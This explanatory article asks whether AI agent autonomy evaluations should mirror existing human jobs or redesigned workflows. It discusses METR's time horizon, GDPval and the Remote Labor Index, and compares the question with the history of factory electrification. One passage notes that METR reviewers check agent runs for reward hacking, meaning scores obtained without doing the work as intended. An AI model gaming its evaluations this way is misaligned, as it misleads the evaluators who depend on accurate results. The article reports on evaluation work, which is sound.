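# Should agent autonomy evaluations target existing human roles or redesigned workflows?

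## What are agent autonomy evaluations, and what would it mean to redesign the work?

An agent autonomy evaluation tests how much work an AI system can complete without human help. AI companies and outside testers run these evaluations on new models, and people use the scores in economic forecasts and judgements about danger. Most are based partly on human jobs, using tasks that people already do for a living, the hours those tasks take them, or the standard their employers accept. Evaluators and economists disagree about whether this approach gives a fair picture or whether testers should start from work reorganised to suit AI.

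Definitions of *agent* vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent makes plans, adapts as uncertain results come in, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A workable definition between these two is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. The tools, the memory and the code that connects them to the underlying model are together called the *scaffold*, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause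 harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

*Autonomy* has two meanings, and an agent can rank high on one and low on the other. The first is latitude, or how far an agent works before it involves its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses this meaning and proposes a test in which the agent first attempts a task alone, then with as much help as it needs to reach a set score. The record of that help determines its level. The second meaning is capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can finish from end to end, above a set success rate, without human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "autonomy" only for latitude and treats benchmark performance as a separate property.

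An agent's latitude in practice can differ greatly from its capability. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, and that only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had meanwhile estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a *time horizon* of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures the human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limits. An agent that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person would. The dispute over roles and workflows concerns capability tests of this kind. Testers normally connect a model to a scaffold, give it a task and score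 the result, although *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a cheaper method that inspects the agent's code without running it.

Forecasters want such scores because directly measuring what models can do gives earlier evidence than adoption rates and growth figures, which lag behind the technology. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of 44 occupations, that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

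Safety evaluators want the scores for a different reason. METR built an early set of test materials to detect "potentially dangerous autonomous capabilities", and acknowledged that the tasks were not closely tied to particular threats. The tasks measured something more like a general ability to do engineering and research, with the level of a human professional as the reference point.

The same number often serves both purposes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, discusses what growing autonomy implies for dangerous capabilities. It also extrapolates the trend to predict that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. But a forecaster wants to know what ordinary firms will get out of an agent, while a safety evaluator wants to know the most that anyone could get out of it,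 including people who don't have to fit it into an existing workplace.

### One insurance claim, handled two ways

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, an office at an insurance company pays customers for food that spoiled in a power cut. When a claim form arrives, a clerk types it into the claims system, checks that the policy covers spoiled food, looks up whether the power failed at that address, checks for signs of fraud and works out a payment. A supervisor approves the payment, and the accounts department sends the money.

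Each of those actions is a *step*, the smallest unit of work in a process. A *task* is one or more steps that someone assigns together and judges by a single result. "Assess this claim" is a task that runs from checking cover to working out the payment, and the supervisor judges it by the final recommendation. The clerk's *role* also includes answering the phone and chasing missing documents, as well as authority, such as the power to demand a receipt, and responsibility when a payment goes wrong. The *workflow* is the whole ordered series of steps, hand-offs and checks that turns a form into a settled claim, and it spans several people's roles.

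The task is a less stable unit than it looks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how a firm divides production between people and AI. The steps of production are fixed, but the firm chooses how to group them into tasks. Each step is a separate task without AI, but with AI the firm may combine several neighbouring steps into one task whose final output a worker checks. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) says in its summary of the model that the tasks themselves change once AI is introduced. A tester who takes a task from the clerk's job therefore also keeps a boundary drawn with clerks in mind.

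Suppose an agent takes over the clerk's job, using the same claims system and forms, making the same checks in the same order, and passing its recommendation to the same supervisor. If it takes two minutes per claim instead of the clerk's 20, the clerk's backlog disappears, but the supervisor's remains and may well grow, because recommendations now arrive faster than one person can read them. A customer who used to wait four days for the money might now wait three.

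In a process rebuilt around agents, the online form feeds the claim straight into the system, so nobody types it in. The checks on cover, power failure and fraud run at the same time, since no single clerk has to do them in turn. A final agent writes a one-page summary, which a person reads before a payment goes out. Any claim the agents would refuse goes to an experienced claims handler with the full file, and each week someone re-examines a sample of paid claims from scratch. The clerk's old job is now split among the agents, the person who reads the summaries and the claims handler. Demirer and colleagues call the agents' part of the work an *AI chain*, meaning consecutive steps that AI carries out with a human check only at the end.

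The German insurer Allianz has built something close to this. Its Project Nemo has handled small food-spoilage claims in Australia since July 2025, and Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the seven agents involved. One plans the work, one handles data security, and four check the cover, the weather, possible fraud and the payout. The seventh, an audit agent, writes up their decisions for a person, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that person less than five minutes after the customer files it. Settlement still takes a few hours or a day, so most of the remaining delay presumably comes from the human decision and whatever follows it.

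Before Nemo, by that account, such a claim could take four days or more; Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* puts it at about seven days. These are the company's own numbers, and neither account compares Nemo with an agent that simply does a clerk's existing job, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the redesign. The accounts do show that where to put the human check is a design decision. A person makes every payout decision in Nemo, while Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its claims in 2025 and sends cases to human experts when the system is uncertain.

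Redesign also comes in degrees. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm in the short run keeps its jobs as they are and chooses only where to use AI within them, while in the long run it also redraws the jobs. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a study of agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes a recurring failure at the low end of redesign, in which the firm buys a tool, grants access, sends out a short training link and waits for productivity to rise.

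To tell how far a firm has moved from there, *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what the agents may recommend, decide or carry out, where people review or overrule them, and what happens to unfamiliar cases and failures. The paper also warns that an agent may shorten the time to a first output but lengthen the time people spend checking and repairing it. This *verification cost*, the human time needed to check an AI output and have it redone if it fails, applies to a redesigned process as much as to an old one, and redesigning a process does not by itself make it better.

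### Three choices in the design of a test

Anyone who wants to test an agent for the claims office has to choose a unit, a setting and a yardstick.

The *unit* may be a task, a role or the whole process. Tasks are the common choice, partly because they are easier to mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, assessing 500 insurance claims is one short task repeated 500 times. Running the office in the week when 500 claims arrive after a storm involves more than repeating that task, because someone has to decide which claims go first, which customers to ring and what to do when the weather records are missing.

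The *setting* consists of the interfaces, information and hand-offs around the agent, which a designer can build for people or for machines. That choice affects results. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents across several occupations and found that agents write code even for open-ended, visual tasks, while people work through what they see on the screen. This reliance on code disrupted and slowed human workflows when agents automated them, but did so far less when agents assisted. An agent that performs poorly on the clerk's screens might do well with a direct connection to the policy database.

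The setting also includes information and authority. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical difficulty from *organisational difficulty*, which comes from needing other people's information, approval or work. In their example, an employee must establish the service dates of staff after a merger. The task itself may be trivial, but the facts are scattered across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other sources, some of which may conflict. Many benchmarks remove this difficulty by giving the agent access to everything relevant and the authority to act. The result is an office where every file is complete and nobody has to wait for the supervisor, which resembles neither the clerk's office nor a redesigned one.

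The *yardstick* may be human time, human quality or the output of the whole process. METR uses human time. Patwardhan and colleagues use human quality, asking experts to compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. An insurer that tracks the days from claim to payment is measuring the output of the whole process. Human time is hard to use for long tasks because somebody has to do them first. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

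A designer can make each choice separately, as four illustrative tests for the claims office show.

| Illustrative test | Unit | Setting | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent assesses 200 old claims on the clerk's screens | Task | Built for people | The clerk's minutes per claim |
| The agent assesses the same claims through direct data connections | Task | Built for machines | Agreement with experienced clerks |
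| The agent does the clerk's whole job for a month, phone included | Role | Built for people | What the supervisor expects of a clerk |
| Agents and staff run the rebuilt office for a month | Whole process | Built for agents, with human reviewers | Cost, delay and errors per settled claim |

A *role-based evaluation* takes its tasks and its standard of success from an existing human job. The test with direct data connections is still role-based, even though the agent no longer uses the clerk's screens. Published tests also mix these choices. METR bases its measure on how long human experts take, and it generally gives them the same instructions and resources as the agents. But it leaves out the background knowledge that comes with a real job, and advises readers to think of the human as a new hire or a freelance contractor.

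The dispute is largely about what a test should hold fixed. Defenders of human roles regard them as the only stable yardstick, because models and scaffolds change every few months and no two insurers would rebuild the same office alike, while an hour of a clerk's work means roughly the same thing from year to year. Cotra, who works at METR, considers human expert time the most useful way to make benchmark scores intuitive (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Fithian also credits it with giving interpretable units in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's results. Critics answer that these tests measure a new technology inside the old arrangement, much as if engineers had rated electric motors by how well they turned the shafts of a steam-powered mill. Wu and colleagues call workflows the missing unit of analysis. *AI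 Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab object to comparing a machine alone with a person alone, and want tests of human–AI teams. A team can work in an unreformed office, however, so this objection does not by itself favour redesign. For the claims agent, a defender of human roles would report how many hours of a clerk's assessing it can replace, and a critic would report what a correctly settled claim costs after the insurer has rebuilt the office.

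## How do current evaluations rely on human jobs?

GDPval, METR's time horizon and the Remote Labor Index are among the best-known tests of how much work AI can do, and each draws on human employment in a different way. GDPval takes its tasks from job descriptions and its standard from professionals who hold those jobs. The time horizon uses the hours that experts need to complete tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that clients bought from freelancers, along with the clients' standard for accepting them. All three leave out parts of the job, which limits what a reader can infer from their scores.

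### GDPval and the professional's deliverable

GDPval draws its tasks from 44 existing occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, normally five per sector. To identify mostly digital occupations, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They had the OpenAI model GPT-4o label every task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with extra weight on relevant, important and frequent tasks.

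Experts then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on real products of their work. Experts needed at least four years in the occupation and averaged 14. Each task pairs a request, often with reference files, with a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The experts matched their requests to O\*NET's list so that the tasks would cover a broad range of the occupation's work. A typical task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take several weeks.

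OpenAI grades models on a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, and has published their prompts and reference files. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The blinding is imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Expert graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

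At the launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Developers have since replaced every model in that first test, so the figure is out of date. In a launch experiment that is still instructive, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt telling it to check its work rigorously and to convert its files to images to inspect the layout. The share of agents that inspected their deliverables this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The experiment changed the procedure but kept the same model and tasks, so it was a redesign on a very small scale.

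GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its prompts also supply the full context, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. Models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context. The paper comes closest to describing a workflow in its estimates of savings. In one scenario, an expert asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it, tries again if it is poor, and does the job by hand if no attempt is satisfactory. This scenario counts the expert's reviewing time, but the task itself is unchanged.

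Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they could later replace the human deliverable with a stronger model's work and keep measuring, so the human standard does not permanently limit the score. But the way work is divided into tasks would still come from the jobs of the mid-2020s.

### METR's time horizon and the expert's hours

METR uses people mainly to measure how long its tasks take. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and many were never real work assignments. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. When no reliable times exist,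 METR uses expert estimates or the times people took when checking the task for faults.

METR then chooses a scaffold on a small development set and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent obtains the score without doing the work as intended. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is:

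p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is where the 50% comes from. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. If β were 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 75 minutes.

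GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks fell in the first third could hand those over and keep the others, but can't identify them from the horizon alone.

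Two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve. METR warns in its note on the measure's limits that an agent that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. METR adds in the same note that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, far more than METR has.

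An hour of expert work also doesn't represent a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI agent, even if it means the same thing to employers from year to year, as defenders of this measure say. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty also differs between fields for tasks that take people the same amount of time. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software.

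These problems affect the level of a horizon more than its trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which could also change the doubling time.

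By early 2026, agents were becoming too capable for the tasks used to measure them. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. By March, Cotra was reporting a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's November 2026 revision, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A year earlier, METR had reported a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so a horizon of a week mostly compares an agent with how long people think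 an expert would need.

For some of the new tasks, METR judged the models' work directly instead of using hours. It asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. This is an employer's standard, based on whether the organisation would use the work.

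### Clients' and employers' standards

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on projects that freelancers had been paid to complete. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 of these projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An agent receives each project's brief and input files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Like GDPval's launch scores, this result describes the agents of 2025.

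In the same autumn, the best agents scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index and nearly 50% on GDPval, although both tests compared them with human professionals. The difference in task size probably explains much of the gap. A Remote Labor Index project took a freelancer about 29 hours on average, compared with seven for a GDPval task, and a client can reject a whole animation because one scene is broken. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that an agent is "as good as a professional" without knowing how much work the professional had to deliver.

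Freelance projects also come from an unusual part of the labour market. Barres and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because coordinating some kinds of work through the market costs too much. By the same logic, work reaches a freelance platform only if a client can describe it in a brief and send it to a stranger. If so, these projects already lacked much of the usual need for colleagues and approvals before evaluators selected them.

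Some organisations have begun to test agents on their own staff's work instead, which keeps more of the setting in which the work is done. OpenAI measured how its coding agents perform in its own AI research (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the group's real work tasks, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

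If OpenAI's agents fail slightly more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is presumably a few hours at most, well short of a week. In a similar comparison at 80% success, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. The benchmark figures are shaky because Naam derived them from Epoch's general capability index, not from METR's measurements of those models. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would make the internal horizons look too short. Even a much smaller gap would suggest that well-specified tasks overstate how well an agent can do a job in its current form. These in-house results don't measure what the same agent could do if the company reorganised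 the job around it.

### Which jobs the tests cover

Agent benchmarks cover existing jobs unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to the occupations and skills in O\*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with around 90% agreement. The benchmarks cluster in computing and mathematics (mainly programming), a field with 7.6% of US employment.

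The gaps appear even in fields where most work is digital. The paper estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples come from management. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of examples, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. The paper attributes the gaps to convenience, because benchmark designers favour fields where they can state a task in plain language and verify the answer easily, which is true of programming but not of much of a manager's work.

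Benchmarks are similarly unbalanced across skills. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. They largely omit interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. GDPval covers more than any other single benchmark, with 47.8% of the occupational categories and 58.5% of the skills. The Remote Labor Index covers 21.7% and 17.1%, though the researchers had only nine of its projects to classify.

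This measure of coverage is generous, because one matching example is enough to mark a category as covered. The researchers deliberately built their categories from human occupations alone, so that existing AI benchmarks would not bias the map. The map can be used to find current jobs that are missing from the tests, such as lawyer, but it is less useful for redesigned workflows because it omits jobs that exist only because agents do most of the surrounding work. One such job is reading the one-page summaries in the rebuilt claims office and deciding which to send back.

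### What the tests remove from a job

Covering more occupations would not by itself make the tests resemble work in a company. Most would still lack the organisational difficulty that Barres and colleagues describe. They would test the technical difficulty that remains once someone has supplied the goal, the inputs and the authority to act.

A task's technical difficulty and its organisational difficulty vary independently. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is technically difficult but organisationally easy. Giving a patient a routine dose of medicine is technically easy but organisationally difficult, because the nurse must wait for a physician to order the drug and a pharmacist to check it. Designing a clinical trial is difficult in both ways, while reading the current stock level from a company's inventory system is easy in both.

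Barres and colleagues split organisational difficulty into six dimensions. The table applies them to the illustrative example of service dates after a merger, where some of the information is also confidential and a deadline makes the order of enquiries matter. The last column gives the number of benchmarks, out of 522, whose developers claim to include each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the service-date case | Benchmarks claiming it |
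|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other activities | Payroll needs the date, and the employee needs payroll's old records | 19 (4%) |
| Information structure | Who or what holds the facts, and whether they agree | The handbook and the merger agreement give different rules | 66 (13%) |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | Only a director may grant an exception | 27 (5%) |
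| Temporal structure | Timing and order | The consultant must reply before the deadline | 34 (7%) |
| Incentive structure | Whether people's aims agree, and what they stand to gain or lose | An earlier date gives a former employee more money | 44 (8%) |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | The merged firm rewrites its handbook halfway through | 45 (9%) |

The 522 benchmarks are the ones that get the most attention in the field, drawn from two public indices, papers that major conferences singled out, and results that at least two of five leading AI companies report for their models. Only 118 (23%) claim any of the six dimensions, and about half of those claim just one. 60% of the papers at least mention such conditions, so the designers evidently know about them. Only 16% measure performance on any of them separately, which a tester would need to tell whether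 an agent failed at the task or at dealing with the organisation.

The dimensions that do appear tend to take a simple form. All 27 benchmarks with an authority structure rely on formal authority, often a written policy that the agent must follow, whereas in a real firm the person with the title may not be the one who decides. In the 66 benchmarks claimed to cover the information dimension, it usually takes the form of documents that contradict each other, and colleagues hold the missing knowledge in only four. Of the 19 benchmarks with interdependent tasks, two place the agent among colleagues in an organisation.

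Coverage is improving. One of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 was claimed to cover an organisational dimension, compared with 42 of the 129 (33%) published in 2026. Barres and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the indices, whose recent versions favour tests of agents. In a separate sample of 523 conference benchmarks that looked organisational or used games, 77% were claimed to cover at least one dimension, so such tests exist, but few are among the prominent benchmarks.

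A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled the benchmarks for this audit using their papers rather than their code or task files. It had to support each positive label with a verbatim quotation. This rule guards against features the model made up, but the audit may undercount because a benchmark can have features that its paper doesn't describe. Two of the audit's four authors work for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI models and may gain from demand for richer benchmarks. Even so, an undercount would have to be very large to reverse the finding, which is consistent with GDPval's list of limitations. Barres and colleagues found none of the six dimensions in either GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because in both the agent works alone and receives its materials at the start.

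There are good reasons to design tests this way. Barres and colleagues accept that holding the organisation constant can be essential for isolating technical skill, and changeable surroundings make results harder to reproduce. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark they discuss and whose first author is Barres, shows how to keep some of that control. Researchers used it to compare an agent that acts alone with one that must guide a simulated user through the steps. Success dropped substantially in the second setting, and the difference measures how much depending on someone else reduces performance.

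Putting the colleagues and approvals back would make a test more faithful to the existing role, which is a different aim from testing a redesign. The taxonomy is based on the existing division of work, with agents joining organisations built around people. A redesign might deliberately remove some of these difficulties. In the merger case, the firm could put every employment record into one database and write a single rule for conflicts, making the service date a simple lookup. An agent that could reconcile five contradictory sources would then have no advantage over one that couldn't.

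A test that hands the agent a complete file matches the redesigned insurance office only at the moment when the agent starts work. Someone has to build the data connections that fill the file, keep them running, and decide what happens when the weather service has no record for an address. Someone also has to catch wrong payments afterwards. The task "Assess this claim, documents attached" leaves out all of that work, as well as the clerk's phone calls to customers who forgot their receipts.

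## What do electrification and computing show about redesigning work?

Some critics compare today's agent tests to rating an electric motor by how well it turned a steam mill's shafts. American factories did use motors that way at first, and the large gains came about 40 years later, after manufacturers had rearranged their machines and put up different buildings. Economists revived this history when computers seemed to do little for productivity, and they now apply it to AI. The record is good enough to estimate what a test of a motor would have found at the time, although economic historians disagree about how much of the later boom came from electricity.

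### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system from the accounts of engineers who worked with it. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were working. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped, and if the engine broke, the whole factory stopped. Belts also ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through these holes.

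Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and kept the same shafts, belts and machines. In 1895, F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill's owners wanted cheap power from a dam upriver, and a wire was an easy way to bring it in. Devine points out that keeping the shafts seemed sensible at the time, because owners understood them and had to change only the power source.

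During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. With this *group drive*, managers could run one workshop overtime while the rest stood still, and they could put machines for related operations side by side. Factory buildings also began to change. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that belts from a central shaft could hardly have served. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%.

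The last stage, *unit drive*, gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Factories could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Cranes could cross the space where the belts had been, rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. The roof no longer had to hold up the shafting. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that manufacturers could build single-storey plants in which materials moved through in a line. But each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group.

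Engineers argued about the two systems for decades, and one at General Electric was still recommending group drive for some uses in 1926. Nobody collected figures on which system factories used. Devine infers from the technical literature, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. The available figures cover all electric drive in American manufacturing, whatever the layout:

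| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, yet output per hour rose by only 12%. Over the next ten years it rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital recovered after falling for four decades. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, with faster growth in 13 of 14 industry groups. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) statistically links about half of that acceleration to the spread of motors on the factory floor.

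### What a test of a motor would have found in 1900

Suppose an engineer in 1900 had tested an electric motor the way most evaluators now test agents, by putting it into the existing process. The engineer would have kept the building, shafts and machines, replaced the steam engine with the motor, and compared the cost of power. In a large factory, steam might well have been cheaper. The electrical engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper where a plant needed little power. Large steam engines were fairly efficient, so a big plant gained only if it could bring in cheap power from a distance. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, likewise concludes that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established.

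A test of group drive would have shown larger coal savings, of 20 to 25%. But fuel for generating electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so a 25% saving would have cut total costs by at most 0.75%.

Manufacturers who had switched to electric motors reported much larger benefits. Crocker, summarising their accounts in 1901, said output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

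These were testimonials from owners who had chosen to electrify and were willing to talk about it, and nobody recorded what the same owners could have gained by reorganising a factory that kept its shafts. But the reported gains were so much larger than the fuel savings that fuel would still be the smaller benefit even if the reports were heavily exaggerated.

The fuel test would still have been useful to an owner who planned to keep the shafts for another ten years, but it would have misled an investor who wanted to know what electric motors were worth to manufacturing.

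The engineer could instead have tested a workshop rebuilt with a motor on every machine. This would have shown more of the benefit, but probably still much less than factories achieved in the 1920s. In 1901 toolmakers generally built their machines for belts, and some of these machines ran only marginally better with their own motors. Three years later another engineer, F. B. Duncan, called for a "complete re-design" of machine tools for use with motors alone. Most factories also had no cheap supply of electricity from a utility. A test of a redesigned process can only use the equipment and know-how of its own day, so it too can underestimate what a technology will eventually do.

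### Why the gains came late

Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*. Trajtenberg and Bresnahan define the term by three properties in *General Purpose Technologies*. Many industries use the technology, it can keep improving, and its improvement makes research and development more productive in those industries, which they call *innovational complementarity*. In factories, cheaper and steadier motors gave toolmakers a reason to design new lathes, which in turn made the motors more valuable.

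Complementarity also helps explain the delay, because the motor's full value depended on things others had yet to build. Steam-powered factories that still worked were too valuable to scrap, so the best electric plants appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway. Many older plants added motors to their existing shafting, so they had more equipment for the same output. The price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–17. Design knowledge was also scarce, and David's 1990 paper describes factory architects and electrical engineers working out the new designs one site at a time. The Detroit Edison Company tried to speed this up in 1905 by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free.

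Reorganisation also distorts productivity figures while it is under way, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the *productivity J-curve*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2019), they argue that general-purpose technologies require firms to make "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" and to rethink how they organise production. Intangible investments produce things like new procedures or a trained workforce, which accountants rarely record as assets.

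In the insurance office example, again with illustrative numbers, 20 people settle 10,000 claims a year, or 500 each. The company then assigns four of them to rebuild the process for a year, and the other 16 settle 8,000 claims. Measured productivity falls to 400 claims per person, although the four also produced something of value. If the accounts included their work as the equivalent of 2,000 claims, measured productivity would have stayed at 500.

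Suppose the 20 people later settle 15,000 claims a year in the rebuilt office. Measured productivity rises to 750 claims per person, but this overstates the gain because the accounts omit an input the company paid for, the new process. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the rebuilding and too high afterwards. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% above the official measure.

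Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* had earlier presented a growth model with a similar shape, in which productivity grows slowly or even falls until enough complementary investments are in place. A more recent model derives such a curve from the structure of a workflow. A trial of a redesign that lasts a few months may fall entirely within the dip. But a bad redesign also lowers productivity at first, so an early loss is not a sign that gains will follow.

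### Computers and the re-engineering movement

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

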